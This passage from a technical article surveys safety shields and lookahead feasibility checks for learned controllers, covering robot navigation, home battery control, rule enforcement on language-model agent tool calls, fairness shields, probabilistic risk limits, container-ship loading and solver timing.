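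Kim and colleagues also ran shields without this test and counted how many of 500 episodes reached a point where no action was allowed. The shield divides the possible actions into cells to decide whether an action is a repeat, so with fewer cells, each remembered action rules out a wider range of actions.

| Steps remembered | 3 cells | 5 cells | 30 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 | 6 | 0 |
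| 100 | 336 | 30 | 0 |

The shield with 100 remembered steps and 30 cells had no failures in 500 episodes, but the realizability test showed that the shield could run out of allowed actions.

The test can be too cautious because it includes states that the shielded robot may never reach. The workshop's lookahead check would fail a similar test, since no action is completable when three tool jobs remain and only two slots are left. But a controller that starts the day with three slots and uses the check never reaches that state.

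Realizability also doesn't ensure that the solver finds an allowed action in time, and Kim and colleagues list computing time as an open problem. A stored witness plan is available immediately, but it requires predicting later states, which a robot in an unknown environment often can't do.

In their results, how the shield chose a replacement mattered most for a controller that had lost access to its laser readings and needed frequent correction. This controller reached the target in 47% of runs when the shield chose any allowed action and in 69% when the shield chose the allowed action nearest to the controller's proposal. This may be because the proposals still pointed towards the target. For four other controllers, the gain was at most two percentage points.

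### A correction layer on real equipment

*Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning* (Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues, 2024) tested the nearest-action design on four full-size reproductions of a house's electrical system. Each had a battery and solar panels, with heaters that imitated the household's consumption and an electric car charger. Four controllers took turns in the houses, one each based on reinforcement learning, simple rules, decision trees and predictive control, and the test produced 48 days of usable data.

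Each controller set the battery and charger power every 15 minutes. Every 5 seconds, a correction layer solved a small optimization program to find the nearest settings within the limits of the battery, charger and grid connection. All the layer's constraints applied only to the current moment, so it did not look ahead.

A separate rule did account for future charging needs. The house battery had to be full at 15:00 each day, and the car had to reach a required charge before it left. Every 5 seconds, the rule calculated whether each battery could still meet its target with some time to spare. If a battery could not, the rule charged it at full power for a minute.

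This lookahead check used a formula that treated the two batteries separately, even though they shared a grid connection. Near the end of the day, the check could require full power for both at once, which easily exceeded the grid limit, so the correction layer had to reduce the power. An integer program covering the rest of the day could include the shared limit and schedule one battery to start charging earlier.

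The trial also shows why a shield needs a rule for what to do when a correction fails. The correction layer ran almost 830,000 times for each controller and worked 99.97% of the time, which leaves roughly 250 failures per controller. Ruddick and colleagues found no clear cause but suspect that the solver was unstable.

Even when the solver worked, the houses sometimes exceeded the grid limit. The total excess ranged from 27 watt-hours with the decision trees to 594 with reinforcement learning. One major cause was that the batteries delivered less power at low charge than the program assumed, partly because of rules missing from the manufacturers' documentation. At first, the program also left out reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work but still loads the cables. Ruddick and colleagues added it to the constraints after a main circuit breaker tripped.

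### Steering a language model

Language models that act as agents send commands, called tool calls, to other software. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, which checks each call before it runs. Developers write rules such as "confirm the customer's identity before opening an order". Agent-C translates them into logic for an SMT solver, which extends SAT solving to numbers and text. It then works as follows:

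1. The model generates a tool call.
2. Agent-C adds the call to the record of earlier calls and asks the solver whether the record can still satisfy every rule.
3. If the solver answers yes, the call runs.
4. Otherwise, Agent-C discards the call and the model generates another.
5. After a fixed number of failures, the model receives an error message and continues from there.

This resembles ranked tests, except that the model generates its alternatives one at a time. If the model's token probabilities are accessible, Agent-C can go back to the start of the call and make the model less likely to repeat it. With commercial models that don't expose these probabilities, it must resend the whole prompt.

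Formally, Agent-C checks future completability, which means a record passes if at least one continuation satisfies all the rules. Suppose one rule requires every refund to be followed by a receipt for the same amount, and another forbids receipts above €100. A refund of €150 breaks neither rule immediately, but no valid receipt can follow it. The solver would reject the refund, while a check that considered only past calls would accept it.

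Many of the rules concern the past. The paper's main examples are that a customer must already have been identified and that a refund must go to the original payment method or a gift card. The solver also doesn't model how tools will respond. It may treat a later call as successful when the real tool would return an error, so a call that passes the check can still lead to a dead end.

Agent-C does not store the continuation that the solver finds. If the model tries to finish while a required call is missing, the session ends in an error state. A shield that stored the continuation could make the missing call itself. The proof that a finished session follows the rules covers only sessions that end without this error.

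Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, and every run followed the rules. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, the share of shop tasks completed within the rules rose from 76.5% to 80.5%. With Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, it rose from 25.5% to 53.3%. Rejecting calls therefore need not reduce the number of completed tasks, probably because the model can try something else.

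Agent-C had mixed results against AgentSpec, which rejected forbidden calls and returned an error message. With Qwen3-32B, Agent-C completed more shop tasks (53.3% against 37.4%) but slightly fewer airline tasks (35.8% against 38.7%). AgentSpec also missed some violations, so these differences do not measure the effect of steering alone.

A closer test of Agent-C with Qwen3-8B varied only how the model retried. Agent-C completed 42.1% of shop tasks when it backtracked within the call and 36.5% when it sent the whole prompt again. Both versions followed every rule.

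### Training with the check on or off

A designer can add the check after training the controller or use it during training too. Training without the check avoids solving integer programs, but the controller must be able to break rules harmlessly, usually in a simulator. It then encounters corrections to its choices for the first time in operation.

Kim and colleagues trained without a shield, and their best controllers adapted well. Adding the collision rule to one of them reduced collisions from 3% to zero and left its success rate at 87%. The same rule reduced collisions from 78% to zero for the controller without laser readings, but that controller reached the target in only 40% of runs because it often moved back and forth until time ran out.

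Jin and colleagues found that retraining the grid-world agent with the new obstacles in place restored the shortest route. Their alternative avoids retraining by simulating the shield's effect during operation. When the agent's policy would soon lead to an unsafe move, the method uses a model of the environment to re-estimate the value of nearby actions with the shield active. With a prediction horizon of one step, the agent's routes were about 6% longer than the shortest possible.

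If the check is on during training, the designer has to decide how the learner records a replaced action. Suppose the workshop's controller proposes D, the shield runs A and D, and the finished day earns a reward of 1.

- **Credit the proposal.** The learner records that D earned 1, so it has no reason to stop proposing D. Without the shield, it would leave work unfinished.
- **Credit the action carried out.** The learner records that A and D earned 1. This is accurate, but it gives no direct evidence against D. It can also distort training methods that assume every recorded action came from the policy itself.
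- **Penalise the rejected proposal.** With a penalty of 0.3, proposing D earns 0.7, while proposing A and D earns 1. The learner now has a reason to propose a completable action.

Ruddick and colleagues trained their reinforcement learner on the real equipment and deducted €1 of reward whenever its proposal was likely to break a limit. This penalty was large compared with an average electricity bill of about €4.50 a day. The layer still had to correct the learner often, and electricity cost about 25% more with the learner than with the other controllers. The learner had only 12 days in each house and was still learning, and the team did not test a version without the penalty for comparison.

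A mask avoids the question of credit because the learner chooses only among actions that pass. Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on puzzles with a mask that the system learned during training. They compared it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and with a version of PPO that penalises violations. One task was to place ten queens on a chessboard so that none attacked another:

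| Training method | Final reward | Training episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | −0.6 | 100% |
| PPO with penalties | −1.0 | 100% |
| PPO with learned mask | 1.0 | 1.5% |

The mask excluded only squares that an existing queen attacked. The agent still had to learn from rewards to avoid dead ends, where a valid placement leaves no room for the remaining queens. Part of the mask's advantage came from extra information, because it used the puzzle's rules for each action and the other two methods did not have those rules.

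Han and colleagues did not remove the mask after training, so their results do not show how much the agent relied on it. None of these experiments included a direct test, which would mean training the same controller twice, once with the lookahead check and once without, and then running each version with the check on and off.

A designer can still monitor how much the controller relies on the shield by recording the share of proposals the check rejects during training. The share falls if the controller is learning to avoid dead ends and stays high if it continues to depend on the shield. That dependence does not break any constraints while the shield is running, but the shield will often have to replace the controller's first choice with its second choice or the stored plan.

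## Checking when the future is uncertain

A plain integer program shows only that a plan exists in one assumed future, so an unexpected event, such as a power cut in the workshop, can still leave the controller with no feasible plan.

To allow for uncertain events, the designer lists the futures that the check has to cover, such as "no power cut" and "power cut in slot 2". The check can then look for one of three things:

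- **A fixed plan:** one list of actions that meets every constraint in all the futures.
- **Separate plans:** a list of actions for each future, which may differ from the start.
- **An adaptive plan:** a rule that chooses each action from the events seen so far, and meets every constraint in all the futures.

A controller that learns about events as they happen needs an adaptive plan. A fixed plan is an adaptive plan that ignores events, so a check that requires a fixed plan is safe but can reject completable actions. An adaptive plan provides a plan for each future, so a check that requires only a separate plan for each future never rejects a completable action, but it can accept a dead end.

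Research on scheduling with uncertain durations makes the same distinction. *Complexity Bounds for the Controllability of Temporal Networks* (Bhargava and Williams, 2019) uses the terms strong, weak and dynamic controllability for fixed, separate and adaptive schedules. In the simplest networks, which only limit the time between pairs of events, checking whether a fixed or an adaptive schedule exists takes polynomial time. Checking whether every future has its own schedule is coNP-complete. One future without a schedule proves the answer is no, but no known method can quickly rule out such a future in every case. The most optimistic check therefore doesn't always take the least computation. These networks can't express a rule such as "A before B or B before A", which jobs on a shared machine need. With such rules, deciding whether a schedule exists is NP-complete even when nothing is uncertain.

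### A workshop that may lose a slot

Suppose the workshop's day has four slots instead of three. A power cut may stop all work in slot 2, 3 or 4, but at most once, and nobody knows about it until it happens. This gives four futures, one of them without a power cut. The same eight choices as before are immediately valid in slot 1:

| Choice in slot 1 | Plain check | Fixed plan | Separate plans | Adaptive plan |
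|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or D alone | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Exactly one of A, B, C, with or without D | accepts | rejects | accepts | accepts |

After D runs alone, the plain check finds a plan that runs A, B and C in slots 2, 3 and 4. But a power cut would leave only two slots for these three tool jobs, so the controller could not finish them all.

No fixed plan works, whatever the controller chooses first. Slot 1 has room for only one tool job, so at least two must wait, and a power cut could hit either one's slot. Reserving a backup slot for each doesn't help, because two tool jobs would then need four slots and only three are left.

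After A and D, the controller can follow an adaptive plan that runs B in the next slot with power and C in the next one with power after that. At least two of the three later slots have power, so it always finishes. More generally, if n slots remain and the workshop may still lose k of them, a state is completable exactly when there are at most n − k tool jobs left and at most 2(n − k) jobs left in total.

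The only change to the definition of a completable action is that every state that might follow it must be completable. The action must still be immediately valid. The induction proof works as before, because some action passes the check in every state that might occur. The witness plan now has branches, and if the solver runs out of time, the shield follows the branch that matches what has happened. The guarantee covers only the listed futures, so an unlisted one, such as two power cuts in one day, could still leave the workshop with unfinished jobs.

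### Why separate plans are not enough

The check for separate plans gives the right answers in the workshop, but it can fail when the controller has to commit before an event.

Suppose that at eight o'clock a courier can accept or decline a delivery. If the courier accepts, the van has to leave at nine, heading either north or south, but the customer doesn't give the address until ten. A van that has gone the wrong way cannot deliver in time. Whether the address turns out to be north or south, there is a plan that works, which is to accept the delivery and drive in that direction, but neither direction works for both addresses.

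A check for separate plans would let the controller accept the delivery. At nine o'clock the same check would reject driving north, because no plan would then exist for a southern address, and would reject driving south, because no plan would then exist for a northern one. The controller would reach a dead end even though nothing unexpected had happened. A check for an adaptive plan would reject the delivery at eight.

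### Writing an adaptive check as an integer program

A scenario is one complete possible future. The scenario form of the program copies the variables and constraints for each scenario and fixes the controller's proposal in every copy. The copies alone would only test whether each scenario has its own feasible plan, so the program also needs equations that prevent decisions from depending on information that is not yet available.

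*Multi-stage Stochastic Alternating Current Optimal Power Flow with Storage* (2021) states these equations formally. Let x_{t,ω} be the decision at time t in scenario ω. If scenarios ω and ω′ are indistinguishable up to time t, then

x_{t,ω} = x_{t,ω′}.

The usual name for these equations is non-anticipativity constraints. Suppose the workshop has run A and D in slot 1, and the controller learns at the start of each slot whether there is power. One solution is:

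| Scenario | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No power cut | B | C | – |
| Power cut in slot 4 | B | C | no power |
| Power cut in slot 3 | B | no power | C |
| Power cut in slot 2 | no power | B | C |

In slot 2, the top three scenarios look the same, so the equations require the same decision in each. In slot 3, only the top two still look the same. Without these equations, the program would test for separate plans. If all four scenarios had to have the same decision as each other in every slot, it would test for a fixed plan.

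With two jobs, three slots and four scenarios, the program has 24 variables. A designer can instead use one set of variables for each distinguishable situation, called a node. The workshop has two nodes in slot 2, three in slot 3 and four in slot 4, so the program needs only 18 variables and no equations between scenarios. *A Node Formulation for Multistage Stochastic Programs with Endogenous Uncertainty* (2021) gives an example with 15 scenarios and three stages, where using nodes reduces the number of copies of the decision variables from 45 to 21.

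The number of scenarios can still grow very quickly. With two possible outcomes after each stage, T stages give 2^(T−1) scenarios (*Randomized Progressive Hedging methods for Multi-stage Stochastic Programming*, 2020), which is 512 for ten stages and more than a million for 21. Limiting the number of unfavourable events greatly reduces the number of scenarios. With 20 later slots, there are 21 scenarios if the workshop can lose at most one slot, 211 if it can lose up to two, and 1,048,576 if it can lose any number.

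According to *Lagrangian Dual Decision Rules for Multistage Stochastic Mixed Integer Programming* (2020), methods based on scenario trees become unviable beyond three or four stages. That estimate is for trees large enough to give good solutions for a random process. A lookahead check may need fewer scenarios because it only has to find a feasible plan for a limited list of events.

*Multistage Robust Discrete Optimization via Quantified Integer Programming* (Goerigk and Hartisch, 2020) describes a more compact way to write the same question. A quantified integer program orders its variables and marks each one "there exists" or "for all". For the workshop, it would state that there exists a choice for slot 1 such that, for all possible events in slot 2, there exists a choice for slot 2, and so on. A separate set of constraints limits the events, for example to one power cut.

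The program is compact, but it can be very hard to solve. Quantified integer programs are PSPACE-complete, which means they are as hard as any problem that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the problem's size. They are at least as hard as NP-complete problems, and most computer scientists believe they are harder. Goerigk and Hartisch nevertheless solved test problems with up to nine stages. They compared a standard integer programming solver with Yasol, an open-source solver that searches the possible moves and countermoves with a method also used in chess programs.

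A complete adaptive plan can be exponentially large, so Yasol returns only the first decisions and the worst-case cost. The shield can use these to accept or reject an action, but it has no stored plan to follow if the next solve reaches its time limit. A solution to the scenario form contains every branch of the plan.

### Fairness shields

When many histories lead to the same situation, a table can be much smaller than a scenario program. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) uses this to check a trained classifier that accepts or rejects people one at a time, for example in hiring. It measures bias by demographic parity: after a set number of cases, T, the acceptance rates of two groups must not differ by more than κ, whatever sequence of people applies.

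Suppose T is 4 and κ is 0.5, and the shield has already accepted two people from group a. The third applicant is from group b, and the classifier recommends rejection. Rejecting this applicant would make the acceptance rates 1 for group a and 0 for group b. If the last applicant came from b, accepting that person would raise b's rate to ½, and the gap between the groups would be just within the limit. If the last applicant came from a, a's rate would be at least ⅔ and b's would still be 0, so the gap would exceed the limit. The shield therefore has to accept the third applicant. If it then accepts the fourth as well, both rates will be 1.

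For each applicant, the shield sees the group g, the recommendation r and the cost c of changing it. Let v(s) be the lowest expected cost of all future changes from state s. At the end of the T cases,

v(s) = 0 if the bias is at most κ, and ∞ otherwise.

Before the end, if θ(x) is the probability that the next case is x = (g, r, c), then

v(s) = Σₓ θ(x) · min{ v(state after following r), v(state after changing r) + c }.

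The minimum is inside the sum because the shield decides after observing which case occurred. If any possible case leaves both decisions with infinite cost, the sum is infinite. So v(s) is finite exactly when an adaptive plan exists, and a shield that never chooses a decision with infinite cost can't reach a dead end.

The probabilities affect only the expected cost. Cano and colleagues note that a shield that uses inaccurate probabilities may make unnecessary changes but still guarantees fairness. However, the table must include every case that can occur.

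If each state recorded the full history, the calculation would take time proportional to |X × Y|^T, where X is the set of possible cases and Y the set of decisions. With two groups, two recommendations, two decisions and a single cost, 100 applicants could produce 8¹⁰⁰ histories, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. But demographic parity depends on only four counts: how many people from each group have applied, and how many from each group the shield has accepted. With p such counts, the time is at most proportional to T^p · |X|. For 100 applicants and four counts, there are only about 4.6 million possible states.

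A scenario program could also enforce the limit. Each group's size is known within a scenario, so the rule on acceptance rates becomes linear. But after the first of 100 applicants, there are 2⁹⁹ possible sequences of groups among the other 99, and the program would need a separate branch for each. The table combines sequences that give the same counts. It loses this advantage when the rules need many counters, since ten counters that each run from 0 to 100 allow about 10²⁰ combinations. An integer program is then more suitable, as long as only a few events are uncertain.

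Cano and colleagues tested the shields on classifiers trained with five methods, using four public datasets that included credit and criminal justice records. They also tested equal opportunity, which compares acceptance rates only among people who turn out to be qualified.

| Fairness measure | Cases per run | Violations without shield | Violations with shield | Time to compute shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
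| Demographic parity | 100 | 44% | 0% | about 1 second |
| Equal opportunity | 75 | 65% | 0% | about 1.5 seconds |

The loss in accuracy varied widely. With a limit of 0.1, the shields for demographic parity lowered average accuracy by less than 9 percentage points. For equal opportunity between men and women in the German credit data, accuracy fell by more than 50 points. The shield met its constraint in every run, but its decisions in that case would be of little use to a lender.

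Restarting the same shield in each period does not guarantee fairness over several periods. Suppose one person from group a and nine from group b apply in the first period, and the shield rejects them all. In the second period, nine from a and one from b apply, and it accepts them all. The two groups' acceptance rates are equal within each period, but over both periods they are 90% for a and 10% for b.

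Cano and colleagues therefore also tested a shield that accounts for past decisions and recomputes its table at the start of each period. It met the limit in every ten-period run, while repeating the original shield failed in about 4% of runs for demographic parity. The recomputed shield is guaranteed to meet the limit only if enough people from both groups apply. If too few might apply, it stops intervening for that period.

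### Limiting the probability of a violation

Sometimes no action is safe in every possible future. If the workshop could lose any number of slots, even the best first choice might leave jobs unfinished. A designer may then accept a small probability of failure, ν.

The scenario program can express this with a variable z_ω that is 1 if the plan may break the rules in scenario ω. A large constant M switches off that scenario's rules when z_ω is 1, and if p_ω is the scenario's probability, the extra constraint is

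Σ p_ω z_ω ≤ ν.

For example, suppose the power cut has a 10% chance of falling in each of the workshop's three later slots. The controller fails in all three scenarios after D alone, so the probability of failure is 0.3. A check with ν = 0.2 rejects D alone, while one with ν = 0.3 accepts it.

The limit applies to the whole episode, so the check must not reset the allowance at each step. A controller that takes a new 1% risk at each of 50 steps has about a 39% chance of at least one failure.

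Shields for random environments have had the same problem. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) examines a common type that allows an action if its risk is close enough to that of the safest available action. These shields do not guarantee any limit on the total risk. In a simulated battery-management task, a shield of this type allowed every action of a controller that had a 47.9% chance of reaching a bad state, even when the limit was 1%.

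Heck and colleagues also prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems in which no shield can both enforce the limit and leave every safe controller alone. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot to one of two rooms. Each room has a safe action and one that always causes a crash, and the limit is a 50% chance of a crash. A controller that chooses the crashing action in either room alone is within the limit, but one that chooses it in both rooms always crashes.

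If the controller proposes the dangerous action in room 1, the shield cannot determine what the controller would have done in room 2. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with a controller that is within the limit. If it allows the action, it must block the dangerous action in room 2, which interferes with the controller that crashes only in that room.

A shield can make different assumptions about what it can't see:

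- An optimistic shield assumes that the controller would have acted as safely as possible elsewhere. It leaves every safe controller alone but may exceed the limit.
- A pessimistic shield assumes that the controller would have taken the greatest possible risks elsewhere. It always keeps to the limit but blocks many harmless actions.
- A saturated shield decides in advance where to permit the risk, for example only in room 1. It keeps to the limit and can't allow any further controller without breaking it.

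Heck and colleagues have no algorithm that produces a saturated shield directly, but they can approach one by starting with a shield that allows only the safest actions. They add choices from recorded episodes one at a time, keeping each one only if the worst controller that the shield would then allow stays within the risk limit. They can also do this while the system is running, provided that new permissions take effect only in the next episode. If permissions took effect at once, the shield could permit the danger in whichever room the robot had entered, and the total risk could exceed the limit.

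One test used a simulated delivery drone whose controller ignored safety. The limit was a 20% chance of a crash:

| Shield | Chance of a crash | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| Only the safest actions | 0% | 20.7% |
| Risk close to the safest action | 24.0% | 100% |
| Built from recorded episodes | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| Built during operation | 16.0% | 53.8% |

The constructed shields were much less restrictive here than the shield that allowed only the safest actions, but they had no advantage for a drone that chose its actions at random.

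### When the probabilities are estimates

These guarantees require the shield to use the correct probability for every event. Designers often estimate these probabilities from data, and an event that has not yet occurred gets an estimate of zero. But if a robot has not slipped in 100 trials, a standard 95% confidence interval for its chance of slipping still extends up to about 3.6%. After 10,000 trials without a slip, the interval extends up to about 0.04%.

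Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give each probability a range and calculate the risk for the worst values in the ranges. Their shield starts with a violation budget equal to the permitted probability of failure. Before each action, the controller divides the budget among the states that may follow, subject to two rules:

1. Each state must receive at least the lowest risk that the controller could achieve from there, assuming the worst probabilities.
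2. The average budget of the next states, weighted by the worst probabilities, must not exceed the current budget.

Suppose the current budget is 0.10. An action leads to a risky state X with an estimated probability of 0.2 and otherwise to state Y. The controller assigns a budget of 0.30 to X and 0.05 to Y. The average is 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10, so a shield that uses the estimate allows the action. If the data are also consistent with a probability of 0.3 for X, the worst average is 0.125, which exceeds the current budget, so the robust shield blocks this combination of action and budget.

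Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every controller that follows these rules is safe. They also prove that, if the shield uses exact values for the lowest achievable risks, it allows every safe controller in the model with ranges. This is consistent with the impossibility result of Heck and colleagues because the two shields receive different information. In the coin-toss example, the controller would have to divide its budget of 0.5 before the toss, perhaps giving 1 to room 1 and 0 to room 2. The shield would receive this division, which rules out the dangerous action in room 2.

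In tests on three simulated tasks, shields based on single estimates often missed the required level of safety when they had little or moderate data. The robust shields met it, but their controllers earned lower rewards until more data narrowed the ranges. With very little data, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes for each of three training runs, so the proof is stronger evidence for the guarantee than the measured rates.

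The proof assumes that all the true probabilities lie within their ranges, which the experiments ensured with 95% confidence. It also assumes that the data come from the environment where the controller will work.

### Loading container ships

van Twiller, Adulyasak and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Demand Uncertainty in Container Shipping*, compare a learned controller with a scenario program directly. A ship visits a series of ports, and the planner learns how many containers are waiting only when it arrives at each one. The load has to fit on board and keep the ship's centre of gravity within limits, both lengthwise and vertically.

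The learned controller is a neural network that proposes how many containers of each type to put in each part of the ship. Projection layers then adjust the proposal to reduce any violations of the current port's constraints. Van Twiller and colleagues tested several versions on 30 simulated voyages of four ports:

| Method | Voyages without violations | Average profit | Time per voyage |
|---|---|---|---|
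| Learned, with penalties only | 0% | 1,113 to 1,842 (invalid plans) | about 12 seconds |
| Learned, with projection | 100% | 1,318 to 1,494 | 13 to 16 seconds |
| Scenario program | 100% | 1,053 | 2.3 hours |
| Integer program that knows future demand | 100% | 1,714 | 41 seconds |

A version trained only with penalties had a higher reported profit than a planner with perfect knowledge could earn, because its plans broke the rules. Correcting the plans to make them valid lowered the profits of the penalty-only versions to about 1,065.

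The learned controllers with projection earned 25% to 42% more profit than the scenario program and were more than 500 times faster, not counting about 11 hours of training. Replanning has to take less than about ten minutes to be practical on a real ship, so the scenario program was far too slow. An optimal adaptive plan for the true distribution of demand would earn at least as much on average as a learned controller that follows the same rules, so at least part of the profit gap must come from the program's small set of scenarios or other differences between the two models.

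The 100% result is also not a guarantee, because the projection layers reduce violations without strictly ruling them out, and they consider only the current port. A ship could leave one port correctly balanced and unload most of the containers from its bow at the next, and there might be too little new cargo there to restore the balance. This did not happen in the tests, and van Twiller and colleagues note that ships generally become more stable as they fill up. A lookahead check could test for it by requiring that the ship can still be balanced at each later port under every level of demand on the check's list.

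## Solving the check in time

An exact check is of little use if its answer comes too late, as it would with the scenario program for container ships. A shield treats a late answer as a rejection, so if the solver is always late, the shield rejects every choice the controller makes and follows the stored plan instead.

### What each decision costs

The time a check adds to a decision is the number of solves multiplied by the time per solve. Suppose 30 actions are immediately valid and each solve takes 20 milliseconds (ms). These numbers are invented, as are the others in this section that do not come from a named study.

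| Design | Average time per decision | Slowest decision |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | 600 ms | 600 ms |
| Ranked tests | 23 ms | 600 ms |
| Single test, then stored plan | 20 ms | 20 ms |

Ranked tests take an average of 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 80 = 23 ms if the first proposal passes in 95% of decisions and the other 5% need four solves of 20 ms each. In the worst case, the shield has to try all 30 actions.

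Solve times also vary from state to state, so designers should look at the slowest solves as well as the mean. If 99 solves in 100 take 10 ms and the other takes one second, the mean is about 20 ms. But a controller that acts every 100 ms, with one solve per decision, would get a late answer about once every ten seconds.

A time limit on each solve bounds the delay. With a limit of 50 ms and at most three solves per decision, the shield waits no longer than 150 ms before it follows the stored plan. The limit has to cover building the program and reading the solution as well as the search.

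Following the stored plan is safe if the model is correct, so a short time limit can reduce performance but not safety. It does harm only when the action was completable and the solver needed more time to find a plan. If the action leads to a dead end, the shield blocks it whether the solver times out or proves infeasibility. The designer can therefore base the limit on how long the solver takes to find plans that exist, and ignore the slowest proofs that none exists. In Luteberget's railway comparison, the integer-programming method took more than 60 seconds only on cases bound for deadlock. Slow proofs do matter in ranked tests, where they use up the time for testing the next action.

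Tests of different actions are independent, so several processors can run them at once. With 30 processors, computing the mask above would take about as long as its slowest solve. The gain is smaller if the solver already spreads each search over several processors.

### Answers that need no search

A shield can settle many proposals without calling the solver and still give exact answers.

If the current state is the one the stored witness plan predicted, and the controller proposes the plan's next action, the action passes because the rest of the plan is the witness.

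The shield can try adjusting the stored plan to fit the controller's proposal. Suppose the workshop's stored plan is to run A and D, then B, then C, and the controller proposes B and D. Swapping A and B gives B and D, then A, then C. The shield can substitute this plan into the constraints, find that it satisfies them all and accept the proposal. If the adjusted plan breaks a constraint, the check is still unresolved, because a different plan might work.

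For each shared resource, the shield can count how much the remaining work needs and compare that with the amount left. If the work needs more than is left, no plan is feasible, so counting uses of the tool is enough to reject D alone. Passing a count usually doesn't prove that a feasible plan exists. The same state has bench places to spare, for example, but still has no feasible plan.

**Reuse an earlier contradiction.** After D alone, the constraints add up to a contradiction because the tool is needed three times but available only twice. If the controller next proposes to leave both benches empty, the same sum gives the same contradiction, so the shield can reject the proposal just by computing the sum. For A and D together, the sum gives no contradiction, since two uses are needed and two are available, so the shield has to try something else. Whenever an LP relaxation is infeasible,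 the solver can supply the weights for such a sum, and the shield can save them to try on later proposals.

These shortcuts lower the average number of solves but may do little to speed up the slowest decisions, because a proposal that departs from the stored plan and passes every count often requires a long search.

### Making each solve shorter

The shield can solve the LP relaxation before the integer program and reject the action if the relaxation is infeasible. A feasible relaxation confirms that the action leaves a feasible future only if the solution found consists of whole numbers.

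Branch and bound begins with this relaxation anyway, so solving it separately saves little time when there is only one proposal. It saves more with a mask. Suppose each of the 30 relaxations takes 2 ms and 18 of them are infeasible. The shield then solves only 12 integer programs, and the total falls from 600 ms to 60 + 240 = 300 ms.

The shield can also reuse work from the previous decision. Most of the program stays the same from one step to the next, so the shield can keep it in memory and change only the fixed variables and the limits. It can give the solver the old plan as a starting point. Even if the controller has departed from that plan, the later part may still be nearly right, and the solver can often repair it faster than building a new one. The starting point affects only the order of the search, so a search that runs to the end gives the same answer.

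### Solving less often

With shadow tests, the software can safely skip a solve and take the next question from the previous shadow test, because that test remains valid. The only drawback is that the question may measure the examinee's ability less well, since the solver chose it using an older estimate of that ability.

The software can solve again after a fixed number of questions, or only when the ability estimate has moved by more than a set amount. It can also combine the two rules, for example by checking the estimate after every fourth question and solving only if it has moved enough. On a 40-question test, solving once every four questions reduces the solves from 40 to 10. Early in a test, the estimate can jump after a single answer and then jump back, so some of the skipped solves would only have adjusted the shadow test to noise. Later, the estimate moves less, and the old shadow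 test is likely to be close to the best one.

The saving matters most when many people take a test at once. If 1,000 examinees each answer one question a minute and a solve takes 0.1 seconds, the solves need 100 seconds of processor time every minute. Solving only once every four questions reduces this to 25 seconds.

A shield around a learned controller can skip fewer solves, because the controller may propose an action that is not in the stored plan. The designer could let the controller choose only at every fourth step and follow the plan in between. Every constraint would still hold, but the shield would ignore the controller at three steps out of four.

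### Computing during the current action

Many actions take much longer than the decision to start them, and the solver can use that time. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a service robot that has no decision to make until it reaches the end of a corridor. The shield starts to analyse every action available at the far end as soon as the robot enters the corridor, and has computed which ones to block by the time the robot arrives.

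Other agents may move while the robot is in the corridor, so the shield must cover every position they could reach. For each action, it models the next k steps and calculates the lowest achievable probability of a violation. It blocks actions that are too much riskier than the safest one. The method is probabilistic model checking, not integer programming, but the same timing works for a lookahead check. While the workshop runs A and D in slot 1, the solver can start from the predicted state and test every choice for slot 2.

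The answers are exact as long as the solver analysed the state that occurs. But the number of possible states can grow quickly. If four other robots could each be in any of three places, there are 3⁴ = 81 possible states, and testing 30 actions in each, at 20 ms a solve, takes about 49 seconds.

Könighofer and colleagues give no upper limit on the computing time, so the agent must be able to wait if the analysis is late. They recommend the method when the average time between decisions is longer than the average analysis time. Comparing averages is not enough for an agent that cannot wait safely, because individual analyses can still be late. The agent could follow a stored plan in those cases.

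Könighofer and colleagues tested the method on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, and one result bears on whether a designer can avoid the checking by removing the shield after training. In most of their experiments, policies trained with a shield behaved less safely once it was removed than policies trained without one, even when the learner had been penalized for each blocked action. They conclude that a controller trained with a shield also needs it in operation.

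### How long integer programs take

Three studies of robot planning report measured solving times for integer programs with thousands of variables, though none involves shielding a learned controller. The robots have to follow rules such as "visit this region within 150 seconds, stay for 15 seconds and always avoid the obstacles", written in signal temporal logic (STL), a temporal logic for continuously changing quantities such as position.

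#### Growth with the size of the task

Le, Noorani and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Robust Path Planning with Piece-Wise Linear Trajectory for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, compared two ways to describe a robot's path. The usual way has a set of variables for every second of the task. Theirs uses a smaller number of waypoints, each with a place and a time, joined by straight lines. They solved both versions with Gurobi, a commercial solver, and stopped it after 1,000 seconds.

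| Task | Path description | 0-or-1 variables | Time to reach the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two regions, 8 obstacles | 23 waypoints | 7,724 | 14 s |
| | 30 waypoints | 11,805 | 165 s |
| | 100 one-second steps | 7,215 | 95 s |
| Three regions, 20 obstacles | 25 waypoints | 16,636 | 38 s |
| | 27 waypoints | 18,646 | 160 s |
| | 300 one-second steps | 48,275 | 630 s |
| Five doors with keys | 35 waypoints | 11,855 | 251 s |
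| | 200 one-second steps | 111,986 | no result in 1,000 s |

The number of variables is a poor guide to solving time. In the first task, the program with 7,215 variables took almost seven times as long to solve as the one with 7,724. In the second, adding two waypoints increased the number of variables by 12% and quadrupled the solving time.

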